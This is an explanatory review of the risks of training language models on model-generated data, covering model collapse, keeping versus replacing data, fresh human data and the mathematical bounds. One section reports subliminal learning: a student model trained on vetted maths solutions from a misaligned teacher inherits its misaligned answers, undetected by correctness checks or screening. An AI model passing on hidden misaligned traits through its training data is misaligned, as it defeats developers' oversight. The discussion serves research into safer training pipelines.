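# Safeguards for training on model-generated data: human data, verification, provenance and choice of teacher

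## How synthetic data enters training and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, mostly text from the internet. This stage uses most of the data and produces a base model, a set of weights with broad knowledge that isn't specialized for any task. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on smaller, chosen datasets so that it can, for example, answer questions helpfully or write sound code. In distillation, a teacher model generates examples and a student model learns to imitate them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), distillation has made fine-tuning far more efficient, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art teacher.

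Synthetic data is training data that a model wrote or labelled. The safety report's definition also includes the output of other algorithms and of simulations. Human data is text that people wrote without a language model; papers often call it real data. The synthetic share, written α, is the fraction of a training set, or of a new batch, that models generated.

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed the published papers on the Llama, GPT and Phi model families. They found that developers reuse older training data and add newly collected text when they train later models, though papers since 2023 disclose too little to trace this in detail. Some of the new text is now the output of earlier models. The resulting cycle is called a self-consuming loop, and one pass of generating data and retraining is a round,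 which papers also call a generation or an iteration.

### How generated text gets in

Developers deliberately generate much of the synthetic data used in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models, most of them pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the training data. The developers wanted to go beyond what natural text offers, and nearly 17% of their corpus consists of worked problems with explicit reasoning. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes over 8 trillion tokens that the data firm DatologyAI generated for Arcee's Trinity Large model. DatologyAI produced most of them by selecting high-quality web documents and rewriting them in various ways, for instance in a different format. Rephrased text is at least based on a source document. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further, with a recipe in which the whole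 training corpus is synthetic.

Developers also train models on text generated by other models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used reasoning outputs from its large R1 model to fine-tune smaller ones, and Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) write in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that companies routinely train on the outputs of earlier versions and of competitors' models. Generated text can also reach a model through published datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose developers took most of their web data from Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection, which includes rephrased documents, question-and-answer versions and translations. They repeated the synthetic portions for several epochs (passes through the data) and left out the large medium-quality pools, which gave Nvidia's generated text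 more weight in training.

Model-generated text also enters training data unintentionally, through web crawls. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. After correcting for detection errors, they estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had generated or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was lower on well-connected sites, at 11.6% of pages in the most central tier of the web's link network, compared with 27.5% in the least central. Because these figures count whole pages, including those that a person wrote and a model polished, a crawl with 24% of such pages does not imply a training set with α = 0.24, which also depends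 on what the developer's filters let through.

### The experiment behind the worry

Much of the concern about synthetic data goes back to an experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024). The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means roughly that the model is as unsure of each token as if it had to pick among 34 equally likely ones.

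The researchers then had the fine-tuned model read each block of 64 tokens in the training set and generate the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and continued for nine rounds. They ran the whole process five times with different random seeds. When no original text was kept, the models' perplexity on the real test text rose by 20 to 28 points. This is a serious loss, but a model with a perplexity in the fifties still predicts Wikipedia text far better than untuned OPT-125m, which has a perplexity of 115, and the researchers note that the later models did learn some of the task.

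In another version, each round also included a random 10% of the original text, and the damage was minor. Shumailov and colleagues plot perplexity for those runs on an axis that stops at 42, while the axis for the runs without original text stops at 60. This version also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

The later models' output degraded in two ways. More and more of it was text to which the first model assigned high probability, while a growing fringe was text the first model would never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model wrote a muddled passage about Revival architecture. By the fifth round the continuation was a list of languages, and by the ninth it was a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Penalising repetition did not help. It pushed the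 models towards less likely continuations, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

None of this measures the loss of individual facts, and the more precise argument about rare content is mathematical. Suppose a training set holds M samples, each with probability q of containing some word or fact. The chance that none of them contains it is (1 − q)^M, or about 37% when q = 1/M. If the next model copies the frequencies in its data exactly, it gives the missing item a probability of zero, and no later round can recover it from the model's own output. Shumailov and colleagues show that, if this goes on long enough, only one item is left. They also show that a bell curve, refitted each round to a fixed number of its own samples, narrows until it has no spread. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time to lose a word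 is roughly proportional to the number of times it occurred in the original corpus, so a word with ten occurrences would disappear about a hundred times sooner than one with a thousand.

Sampling is only one source of error. A model with too little capacity or an imperfect training procedure also assigns probability to text that no person would write, and the next round of training learns from that text too. Checking the output can remove bad text, but it cannot restore rare items that the model has stopped generating. Restoring them requires data from outside the model.

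This loss of quality or variety over several rounds is called model collapse, though researchers dispute exactly what should count. The *Nature* experiment is a harsh test of it. Its main version uses the "replace" regime, which trains each round only on the newest synthetic data, while the "accumulate" regime adds new data to all the earlier data. Vu and colleagues describe replacement as an interesting but impractical edge case. The *Nature* researchers also did not filter the generated text, and they produced it with beam search, which looks for the most likely continuations. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, warn that generation settings that favour likely text remove rare content from the next training set. However, the *Nature* researchers started each round from the model that did best on real validation text, and they expect that collapse could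 be worse without this help.

### Degradation and inheritance

Collapse builds up over rounds of training, but trait transfer needs only one round and can leave the student's general abilities nearly intact. In trait transfer, a student takes on a teacher's disposition from the teacher's data, even when the data contain no mention of it. Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. In their most practical test, they trained a student on correct solutions to school maths problems from a misaligned teacher (one inclined to harmful answers). The student gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with under 1% for controls.

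Xie and Hu distinguish model collapse from inherited traits. Collapse always makes a model worse, arises from the training loop's own errors, and unfolds over many rounds. An inherited trait may be harmless, and it comes from something outside the loop that shaped the teacher, such as a prompt or a fine-tuning set. This distinction between sources seems a little too neat, since Cloud and colleagues point out that a model may well be misaligned at some point in ordinary development, before its alignment training is finished, even if nobody meant to give it a trait. Xie and Hu also leave open whether an inherited trait persists through repeated distillation.

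A safeguard against one failure may do nothing about the other. Checking answers for correctness works against degradation because it keeps errors out of the next round. But in the test above, the trait was still transmitted even though every maths solution had passed such a check and a language model had screened out any that looked misaligned.

Mixing in other data does somewhat better. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), researchers replaced varying fractions of a biased teacher's 10,000 number sequences with unbiased ones, and the student's borrowed preference for an animal grew as the biased share rose. So dilution weakens inheritance. It does not single out the trait, though, and a developer who wants a large contribution from a teacher cannot dilute that teacher very far. (The researchers diluted with other numbers, not with human prose, so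 how far this carries over to a pretraining mix is anyone's guess.)

Using an unrelated teacher, by contrast, seems to offer real protection against inheritance but does little to preserve rare content. Cloud and colleagues found reliable transfer only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Vu and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of the small model OPT-350m on different sets of science and maths questions, then trained each on the pooled output of all three for 15 rounds. With α = 0.5, the models improved at one another's tasks and their performance converged. As α approached 1, error rose. All three started from the same base model, so the experiment does not test unrelated teachers. Still, the sampling argument applies to any teacher, because students never see content that no teacher generates.

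Leaving out all generated text would deal with both failures, but it would also remove about 45% of the pretraining data for most of the K2-Horizon models.

### The pipeline as a sequence of decisions

A developer meets these problems as a series of choices, roughly in the following order.

1. What human data to keep. Shumailov and colleagues argue that sustained progress needs continued access to the original data and a supply of new text that no language model wrote. Web text from before 2022 has a special value here, because Visokay and colleagues put the generated share of that period near zero.

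2. What to remove. A detector is a classifier or statistical test that estimates whether unmarked text came from a model. It is easier to recognise text that carries a watermark, a statistical pattern that the generating model's operator placed there for a later test to find, or that comes with a provenance record, which stores who or what produced a document, when and with which settings. Provenance matters most for inheritance, where the text itself may give a reader nothing to see.

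3. Which teacher to use. The teacher's abilities are the obvious criterion, but its base model and its training history matter too. A developer who downloads a ready-made synthetic dataset has accepted somebody else's choice of teacher, perhaps without knowing what it was.

4. How to generate. Variety can fail within a single round, before any loop exists. The *K2-Horizon* developers found that at trillions of tokens synthetic data easily falls into a few repetitive patterns, and they treated diversity as the main constraint on their design. Part of their answer was to base the generated text on documents retrieved from an index of 994 million web documents.

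5. How to check the result. A verifier is a check outside the generating model, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a person, that accepts or rejects a sample. Where no correctness check exists, developers can use a judge, a language model that scores samples for quality. Checking has a cost in variety, and the K2-Horizon developers left their synthetic pretraining data unverified for that reason. A team that fine-tunes on a few thousand maths solutions would probably decide otherwise.

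6. Where people step in. They can write new text, label examples, or correct a model's output before the next round learns from it. Human labour is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that synthetic data is already making the later stages of training less labour-intensive. The hours that remain have to go somewhere in particular, and a person reading for factual errors would have passed Cloud and colleagues' maths solutions just as the automatic check did.

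## Keeping earlier data instead of replacing it

Suppose a developer starts with a fixed corpus of human text and trains a new model each round. In the replace regime, the first model trains on the corpus and generates a synthetic dataset of the same size, and each later model trains only on the dataset generated by the model before it. In the accumulate regime, each later model trains on the human corpus and all the synthetic datasets generated so far, so the third model trains on the corpus and two synthetic datasets.

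Neither regime adds new human text, so under accumulation the human share of the training data falls to a half for the second model and a tenth for the tenth. Alemohammad and colleagues concluded in 2023, from experiments with image generators, that keeping the corpus only postpones collapse. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that the error in the relevant experiment levelled off. They also prove that, in one simple setting, the damage has an upper limit no matter how many rounds follow.

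### Why the error stops growing

The setting is linear regression, in which a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d input features. In the original data, the number equals the true weighted sum plus random noise with variance σ². The developer finds the weights that best fit T such examples, which differ slightly from the true weights because of the noise. To produce synthetic data, the developer uses the fitted model to predict a number for each of the same T inputs, then adds fresh noise of the same variance. "Error" means the expected squared difference between the model's prediction and the true weighted sum on new inputs, so it excludes noise that no model could predict.

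Let w* be the true weights and eᵢ the shift that round i's noise causes when a model fits that round's batch alone. The first model has weights w* + e₁. Under replacement, the second model fits data centred on the first model's weights, so its weights are w* + e₁ + e₂. The nth model has weights w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ. Each shift adds an expected error of σ²d/(T − d − 1), so the nth model's total expected error is n times that.

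Under accumulation, the second model fits two equal batches at once, and its weights are the average of what the two would give separately: half of (w* + e₁) plus half of (w* + e₁ + e₂), or w* + e₁ + e₂/2. For the third model, the two older batches together still give w* + e₁ + e₂/2. The new batch gives the same thing plus e₃, but it makes up only a third of the data, so the result is w* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3. In general, round i's noise comes in with a factor of 1/i, and because the error is squared, it contributes 1/i² of a unit:

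- Replace: error = n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)
- Accumulate: error = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. The shift e₁ keeps its full size because every synthetic batch comes from a model that already has this error, so no amount of synthetic data can average it away.

The accumulation formula is an exact equality, and only the π²/6 is a bound. The proof requires at least d + 2 examples per round, uncorrelated features with equal variance, plain least squares, and the same inputs in every round. (The replacement formula comes from earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe.)

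Accumulation also gives later models more data, which might explain the whole benefit. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider an intermediate case in which the nth model trains on n batches, all from the latest model. The factor is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which grows slowly but without limit. With T = 1,000, d = 100 and σ² = 1, one unit of error is 100/899, or about 0.111, and the three regimes compare as follows.

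| Model | Replace | Replace with n new batches | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (original data only) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2nd | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10th | 1.11 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 100th | 11.12 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.18 |

When data accumulates, most of the damage comes early. The second model accounts for almost 40% of the eventual damage, and 85% has occurred by the tenth model.

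### Stories, molecules and faces

Regression models only relabel existing inputs, whereas language models write new text. To see whether the pattern carries over, Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained small language models on TinyStories, a 470-million-token dataset of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a dataset of the same size, and a newly initialised model then trained for one epoch on either that dataset alone or the original data plus all the generated datasets so far.

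The smallest model, a GPT-2 with 9 million parameters, started with a test loss of 1.82, a perplexity of about 6. The fourth GPT-2 in the sequence had a loss of 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. By the tenth round of replacement, the loss was 2.91, a perplexity of about 18. Three Llama 2 models with 12 to 126 million parameters followed the same pattern. By the fourth round, their losses had risen by 0.53 to 0.66 under replacement and fallen by 0.12 to 0.14 under accumulation. The control for dataset size matched the regression's prediction. When the fourth GPT-2 trained on a larger but wholly synthetic dataset, its loss was 2.18, lower than with ordinary replacement but still higher than at the start.

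Generation settings mattered far more when new data replaced earlier data. The researchers lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes a model favor its most likely continuations more strongly, and the tenth model's loss reached 9.85, a perplexity of nearly 19,000. When data accumulated instead, at the same temperature, the fourth model's loss was 1.75, almost the same as before.

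Another of the paper's results suggests that the losses fell because the models needed more training, not because the synthetic stories were good training data. On a fifth of the dataset, the first model had a loss of 2.56. The fourth model under accumulation, trained once on the original stories and on three synthetic batches, reached 2.28, while three passes over the original stories alone brought the loss down to 1.99. So the models hadn't trained for long enough, and repeating the original text lowered the loss more than adding generated text did. The paper's comparison also gives accumulation losses only up to the fourth model. And since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in this experiment are synthetic too.

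The results for molecules look similar. The researchers trained a diffusion model, which generates samples by gradually removing noise, on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. Over eight rounds, test loss stayed roughly constant with accumulation. With replacement, it jumped in the first synthetic round and then changed little, so the harm did not build up steadily as it does in regression.

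The image experiment is less reassuring. It trained variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short code and learn to rebuild it, on 200,000 photographs of faces. Each round added 163,000 generated images. With replacement, the model ended up producing a single face over and over. Accumulation preserved broad variation, such as gender, but the test error still rose slowly, and glasses and accessories disappeared from the generated faces. The model could still represent glasses and hats, since it reconstructed them in photographs it was given. A developer who looked only at average loss could miss their disappearance from the generated images.

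Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention a conflicting result from Martínez and colleagues, who used a different architecture and a much smaller dataset and saw image quality deteriorate fast even when they accumulated data. This seems to have happened only when each synthetic batch was twice as large as all the data accumulated so far.

### Training on a fixed-size sample

Over ten rounds, full accumulation requires 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 batches' worth of training, compared with 10 for replacement. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked whether the protection survives when a developer keeps all the data but trains each model on a fixed-size sample of it.

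Kazdan and colleagues first tested plain accumulation in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. One was the bell curve that narrows to nothing when each round's data replaces the last. They derived a formula for the long-run result under accumulation. On average, the curve keeps about 98% of its original variance with 100 samples per round, and 84% with only 10. With 100 samples per round, the expected squared error of its centre rises from 1% of the original variance after the first fit to 1.64%, which is very nearly the π²/6 ratio seen earlier.

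Results were more mixed in the second setting, kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each data point and adds the bumps up. Synthetic points sometimes improved the fit by filling gaps between real ones, but in the simplest version the error could still grow without limit, though very slowly, unless the researchers chose the bump width carefully. In the third setting, the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 language models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia, using about 12,500 examples per round. Over ten rounds, the models collapsed when new data replaced earlier data, but not when the data accumulated.

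They tested the fixed-size version in these three settings and two more, linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the test loss was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. It usually levelled off, whereas with replacement it typically kept rising. *Position* (2025), a paper on the assumptions behind research on model collapse, notes that nobody had yet proved the loss must stabilise in the fixed-size version.

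The plateau makes sense, at least roughly. Each model learns from a limited sample and makes its own errors, which don't get smaller in later rounds. But its output is a shrinking share of the pool, so it influences later models less and less. Rare content also benefits, because a fact missing from one round's sample is still in the pool and may appear in the next one.

Vu and colleagues consider this regime the closest match to actual practice because developers so often reuse old training data. It is much harder to find out how developers weight old and new data within a training run.

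To study what a sample should contain, Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on many mixtures of HelpSteer2 examples and output from an already fine-tuned copy, after removing completions longer than 512 tokens. Both the number of real examples and their proportion affected the test loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding some synthetic ones helped, and the best number to add was around 1,024. With more real examples than that, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and a purely real dataset could beat a mixture containing ten times as many real examples. The exact threshold surely depends on the model and task, so it would be a mistake to apply 1,024 to another pipeline. Selecting the output for quality before retraining, which the researchers did not do, might also change the result.

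### Limits of the guarantee

Accumulating data limits the damage but does not prevent it. In the regression example, the error under accumulation ends up 64% higher than the first model's, so it would have been best to keep the first model and stop. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. For a broad class of error measures, a suitable method can learn at least as well from the original data alone as any method can from the original data plus model output. These theoretical models leave out the practical reasons for generating data, such as covering new tasks or producing answers that a verifier can check.

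The ceiling also depends on conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable and is roughly what language-model pretraining aims to do. The paper proves that if the models are smooth enough, accumulation keeps every model close to the truth, even as the share of original data approaches zero. Roughly, this requires that a small change in the parameters produce only a small change in the model's probabilities, and that the data carry information about every parameter. Each batch must also be large enough, but the required size grows very slowly with the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million raises it at most sixteenfold.

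Without smoothness, accumulation can fail immediately. Barzilai and Shamir construct a case in which the true data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first model learns this almost perfectly but has a tiny chance of generating a point between 2 and 3. A batch of synthetic data has a fixed probability of containing at least one such stray point, however large the batch. If it does, the next model can make its training data far more probable by placing a very narrow spike on the stray point, which pulls the rest of the distribution away from the truth. The second model is then badly wrong even though half of its training data are original.

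Barzilai and Shamir call their constructions artificial and expect neural networks to satisfy the smoothness conditions at least approximately. That may be slightly optimistic for large networks, where the data often leave many parameters almost undetermined. Still, the language-model experiments don't appear to show any sudden failure of this kind.

Sample selection is probably a more practical worry. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports simulations in which each round kept only the samples closest to a chosen target. Variety collapsed whether new data replaced earlier data or was added to it. When data accumulated, variety fell quickly at first, then declined slowly over a long period. Keeping old data therefore doesn't make it safe to filter every batch towards one narrow idea of quality.

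### The case for discarding old data

Bakshi and Chakraborty go further and suggest that ordinary retraining on the newest batch may be preferable to accumulation. They analyse a simplified language model that estimates how often each token follows a given context. If every round adds the same amount of synthetic data, the error eventually rises from round to round but converges to a finite limit. They place this limit at no more than 2.64 times the first model's error, but for large batches their recurrence gives about 1.64 times, which agrees with the regression result. If the batches grow, the limit is lower but still above the first model's error.

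Their preference for training only on the newest batch rests partly on memory, since an accumulated dataset keeps growing. It also rests on accuracy, and that argument depends on what the newest batch contains. In their main setting, every new batch includes fresh human data as well as model output. If the batches grow and the human share doesn't fall too quickly, a developer who trains only on the newest batch can get ever closer to the truth. In their simulations, some runs that accumulated growing batches failed to do this, probably because the accumulated data still included the output of early, less accurate models.

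Their formulas give no accuracy advantage to discarding earlier data when there is no fresh human data. Making synthetic batches larger each round can limit the damage from replacement, but accumulation does at least as well with batches of the same size. The researchers also trained a small GPT-2 model, starting with 1,000 Wikipedia summaries of film plots. Perplexity rose severely when they trained only on synthetic summaries, even though the batches grew each round. Accumulation neither improved the model nor harmed it much. The model improved only in a run that added unused human summaries every round.

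The paper's argument for discarding earlier data applies mainly to synthetic data and to developers with a steady supply of new human text. It doesn't support deleting human text.

### What to keep and how to sample it

A pipeline owner should first protect the original human corpus and any human text that arrives later. It makes sense to store the raw documents as well as the cleaned training set, because filtering out rare material may look like a mistake a few rounds later. A separate set of human text should be kept out of both training and generation. Nearly every experiment described above detected collapse by measuring loss on such a set, and a developer who tests on generated text could easily miss the collapse.

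Synthetic batches are more expendable than human data, and the owner should store them separately by round and by teacher. If a teacher later turns out to have an unwanted trait, new students will keep training on its output until somebody can find it and remove it from the accumulated pool.

For the training sample, the simplest method is to draw at random from the whole pool, but this lets the human share shrink every round. With equal batches, a sample of 12,500 examples in the tenth round would contain only about 1,250 from the original data. A better method is to fix the human part first and then fill the remaining places with synthetic data. The regression example gives an idea of the benefit. Suppose each model trains on the original 1,000 examples and only the newest 1,000 synthetic ones. By the same algebra as before, the error levels off at 4/3 of the first model's, or about 0.15.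 Full accumulation ends at 0.18 and needs a dataset that never stops growing. (The right human share in a real pipeline depends on the task and on how much new human text comes in.)

The owner should draw a new sample of human data each round, so that documents left out once can be included later, and should sample rare subjects and languages separately if a random draw could miss them. Synthetic batches should stay small compared with the existing pool, because Martínez and colleagues saw deterioration with very large ones. It is also worth training a comparison model on the human part alone, with extra passes so that both models get the same amount of training. If the comparison model does better on the held-out human text, the synthetic data should be kept only if they help in some other way, for instance by teaching a skill that the human corpus barely covers.

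## How much fresh human data each training round needs

If a developer keeps all earlier data but never adds new human text, the error settles at a level up to 64% above where it started in the regression example. Fresh human text can remove that excess. In some mathematical models a tiny amount is enough, though removing the excess may take an extremely long time.

### Pooling human and generated samples

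Text from a web crawl isn't labeled as human or generated, so Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a developer who cannot tell the two apart and treats all samples alike. The true data follow a normal distribution in several dimensions, and the model is an estimate of its mean and covariance. The developer fits the first model to n_r real samples. In round t, the developer adds n_b(t) new samples, each of which comes from the current model with probability α_t and from the true distribution otherwise, then refits the model to all N_(t+1) samples in the pool.

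Suppose the current estimate of the mean is off by some amount. Generated samples centre on the wrong mean, so on average they leave the error where it was, while real samples pull the estimate back. After the refit, the expected error is the old one multiplied by

1 − (1 − α_t) · n_b(t)/N_(t+1)

The part after the minus sign is the fraction of the whole pool that consists of this round's real samples. Old errors fade away completely only if these reductions, multiplied together over all rounds, come to zero. That happens exactly when the fractions add up to infinity:

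Σ (1 − α_t) · n_b(t)/N_(t+1) = ∞

Turgeman and Tirer prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the mean, the covariance and the whole fitted distribution to converge to the truth. If the sum is finite, some error remains permanently.

Any fixed positive share of real data meets the condition. With equal batches, each new batch's weight in the pool falls roughly as 1/t, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit even after multiplication by 0.01. The real share can even shrink towards zero, if it does so slowly. A share of 1/ln(t + 2) is enough, which means about 14% in round 1,000 and 7% in round 1,000,000. A share of 1/√t, or about 3% and 0.1% in the same rounds, is too little. In that second case the number of real samples still grows without limit, but they arrive when the pool is already too large for them to correct it. (Larger batches change the answer. If every batch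 doubles the pool, its weight stays at one half, and a real share of 1/√t meets the condition after all.)

The catch is speed. For equal batches and a fixed α, the squared error of the mean eventually falls as follows, where N is the size of the pool:

- α below 1/2: as 1/N, the same rate as with real samples only
- α equal to 1/2: as (ln N)/N
- α above 1/2: as N^(−2(1−α))

At α = 0.9 the exponent is −0.2, so halving the error takes 2^(1/0.2) = 32 times as much data and therefore about 32 times as many rounds. At the optimal rate, it takes twice as many rounds. At α = 0.99 the factor is about 10¹⁵.

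These are long-run rates, and the early rounds can be worse. Turgeman and Tirer's simulations start with 20 real samples and add 10 samples per round. In units of a single sample's variance, the first model's squared error is 1/20, or 0.05. At α = 0.9, their recursion gives 0.057 for the second model and a peak of 0.063 for the sixth. The error doesn't return to 0.05 until about the 58th model. By then the pool contains about 77 real samples, which alone would give an error of 0.013. Halving the original error takes about 2,300 rounds, but the third model would reach that level if all the added samples were real.

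Knowing which samples are real can therefore be very valuable, depending on α. Perfect sorting improves the estimate by a limited factor when generated samples are a minority of each batch, but the benefit keeps growing with the size of the pool when they are the majority. With a million samples and α between 0.9 and 0.95, the sorted data are equivalent to about a thousand times as many real samples as the unsorted pool.

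The proof of these rates covers only the mean, although the covariance behaved similarly in simulations. Turgeman and Tirer also repeatedly retrained an image-generating diffusion model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At every α below 1 that they tried, image quality was better in all later rounds than at the start, but it improved more slowly at higher α. With wholly generated batches, quality never improved, though the damage stayed bounded. At high α, the improvement stopped after some rounds, which doesn't fit the theory. Turgeman and Tirer suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible, which is plausible but untested.

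An earlier result has stricter conditions. Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data*, proved that retraining on a mixture of real and generated data is stable if the first model is already close to the truth and the share of real data is large enough. Their work reuses a fixed real dataset and, according to Xie and Hu, includes experiments on diffusion and flow-based image models. For such models, a bad starting point can make retraining diverge, whereas when estimating a mean, real samples pull the estimate towards the truth from any starting point.

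### What one real data point can do

A news release, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), announced that as little as one outside data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". The research behind it is by Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, and the final version, with Di Sarra as a further author, appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026. It concerns exponential families, a class of models in which the probability of an outcome s has the form

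f(s|θ) = exp(Σ θ_a φ_a(s)) / Z(θ)

The φ_a are fixed features of the data, the θ_a are the parameters that training adjusts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This class includes normal distributions, Poisson distributions and the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet made of spins that point up or down.

In the replace regime with a small external supply, the current model generates M samples each round, the developer adds m samples from outside, and the next model is fitted to these M + m samples alone. Maximum likelihood fitting makes the new model reproduce the average features of its training sample. The averages of the next generated sample equal these in expectation but vary slightly at random. Without outside samples, nothing corrects this drift, and once the averages reach the edge of their range they stay there. For N independent spins, every generated spin points the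 same way after a number of rounds roughly proportional to N × M.

An outside sample in every round supplies the missing pull. That pull gets weaker as M grows, but so does the random wandering, and the two effects cancel. Under maximum likelihood, the long-run probability of finding the model at parameters θ is proportional to exp(−2m · D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the source of the outside data. This formula doesn't depend on M, so one real point still matters among any number of generated ones. In a simulation with ten spins, Jangjoo and colleagues added one outside configuration to 50 generated ones per round, and the model hadn't collapsed after ten million rounds.

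In this setting, a model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate, as the Poisson case shows. A Poisson distribution describes counts, such as calls per hour, and its only parameter is its mean. If the true mean is ϑ₀ and each round uses m fresh real counts, the long-run formula gives the model's mean a variance of ϑ₀/(2m), the same as an average of 2m real counts. So with one real count per round, the model ends up about as accurate as an estimate from two real counts, however many counts it generates, and more rounds don't help. In Turgeman and Tirer's setting, by contrast, the error can go to zero because the developer keeps every earlier real sample.

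Jangjoo and colleagues also show that regularisation, which penalises extreme parameter values, can prevent collapse without outside data in some models. It works for their Ising examples, but the mean of a Poisson model with a comparable penalty still shrinks to zero unless the training data includes real counts.

The phrase "in all cases" shouldn't be taken to include language models. King's College London reports similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and describes tests on larger models as future work. In *Lost in Retraining*, a news article from the Trieste physics institute ICTP, Foffano also notes that the models in the study differ from realistic neural networks.

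### When a small synthetic share stops progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion: even if only 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger datasets can stop improving the model. Their main result concerns linear regression on a single mixed dataset of n examples with d features. The real labels follow the true weights, while the synthetic labels follow slightly different ones. The average squared difference between the two sets of predictions is c², so a smaller c² means better synthetic data. For a dataset much larger than d, with label noise of variance σ² and a synthetic share α,

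error ≈ σ²d/n + α²c²

The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and it vanishes as n grows. The second appears because the fit converges to a point between the two sets of weights, a fraction α of the way from the correct set to the wrong one, so its squared distance from the correct set is α²c². With α and c² fixed, more data only brings the fit closer to that wrong point.

With d = 100, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, a 1% synthetic share gives a floor of 0.0001, and the ordinary error doesn't fall that low until n reaches a million. Before then, the synthetic data do little harm. From that point, a hundred times more data would cut the error of a model trained only on real data to a hundredth, but would only about halve the mixed model's error. A 10% share raises the floor to 0.01, which already matters at 10,000 examples.

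The results differ because their assumptions do:

| | Turgeman and Tirer | Jangjoo and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues, main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of synthetic data | Latest model | Latest model | Fixed source with a fixed mismatch |
| Earlier data | Kept | Discarded | One dataset, no rounds |
| Real data | A share of every batch | m samples per round | A fixed share of the dataset |
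| What grows | Number of rounds | Number of rounds | Dataset size |
| Long-run error | Zero, if the sum diverges | Depends on m | At least about α²c² |

The biggest difference is whether the generator improves. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, real samples correct the model, and the corrected model then generates better data. Dohmatob and colleagues find much the same when they let this happen in their own setting. If each round mixes real data with output from the previous round's model, that model's error becomes the mismatch in the next round's synthetic data:

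new error ≈ σ²d/n + α² × old error

After enough rounds, the error settles at σ²d/n divided by 1 − α². This is a third higher than with an equally large all-real dataset at α = 0.5 and about five times as high at α = 0.9, but in both cases it again falls toward zero as n grows.

Dohmatob and colleagues doubt that this would be practical, since it needs plenty of real data, repeated retraining and a reliable way to tell real data from synthetic. In their simulations with equal parts of each, five rounds restored the normal rate of improvement, but the model still did worse than one trained on the real half alone. The formula alone predicts the opposite, because halving an all-real dataset doubles the model's error. One possible explanation is that the real half stayed the same from round to round. Its noise would then never average out, and the loop could not beat a model trained directly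 on that half.

The evidence from language models is more limited than the theory. Dohmatob and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on BabiStories, a set of 2.2 million simple stories, and had it write new versions from the same prompts. Mixing moderate amounts of this synthetic text with the originals slowed the improvement from additional training tokens. They expect improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment mainly shows a delay. The "real" stories were also written by a language model, Mixtral. The performance of small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits did plateau.

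### Weighting the two sources

A developer who knows which examples are human can give them more weight in training. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) shows that when each round brings fresh human examples, this works better than pooling the data. If the human and synthetic batches are equal in size, the best weight on the human batch is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio.

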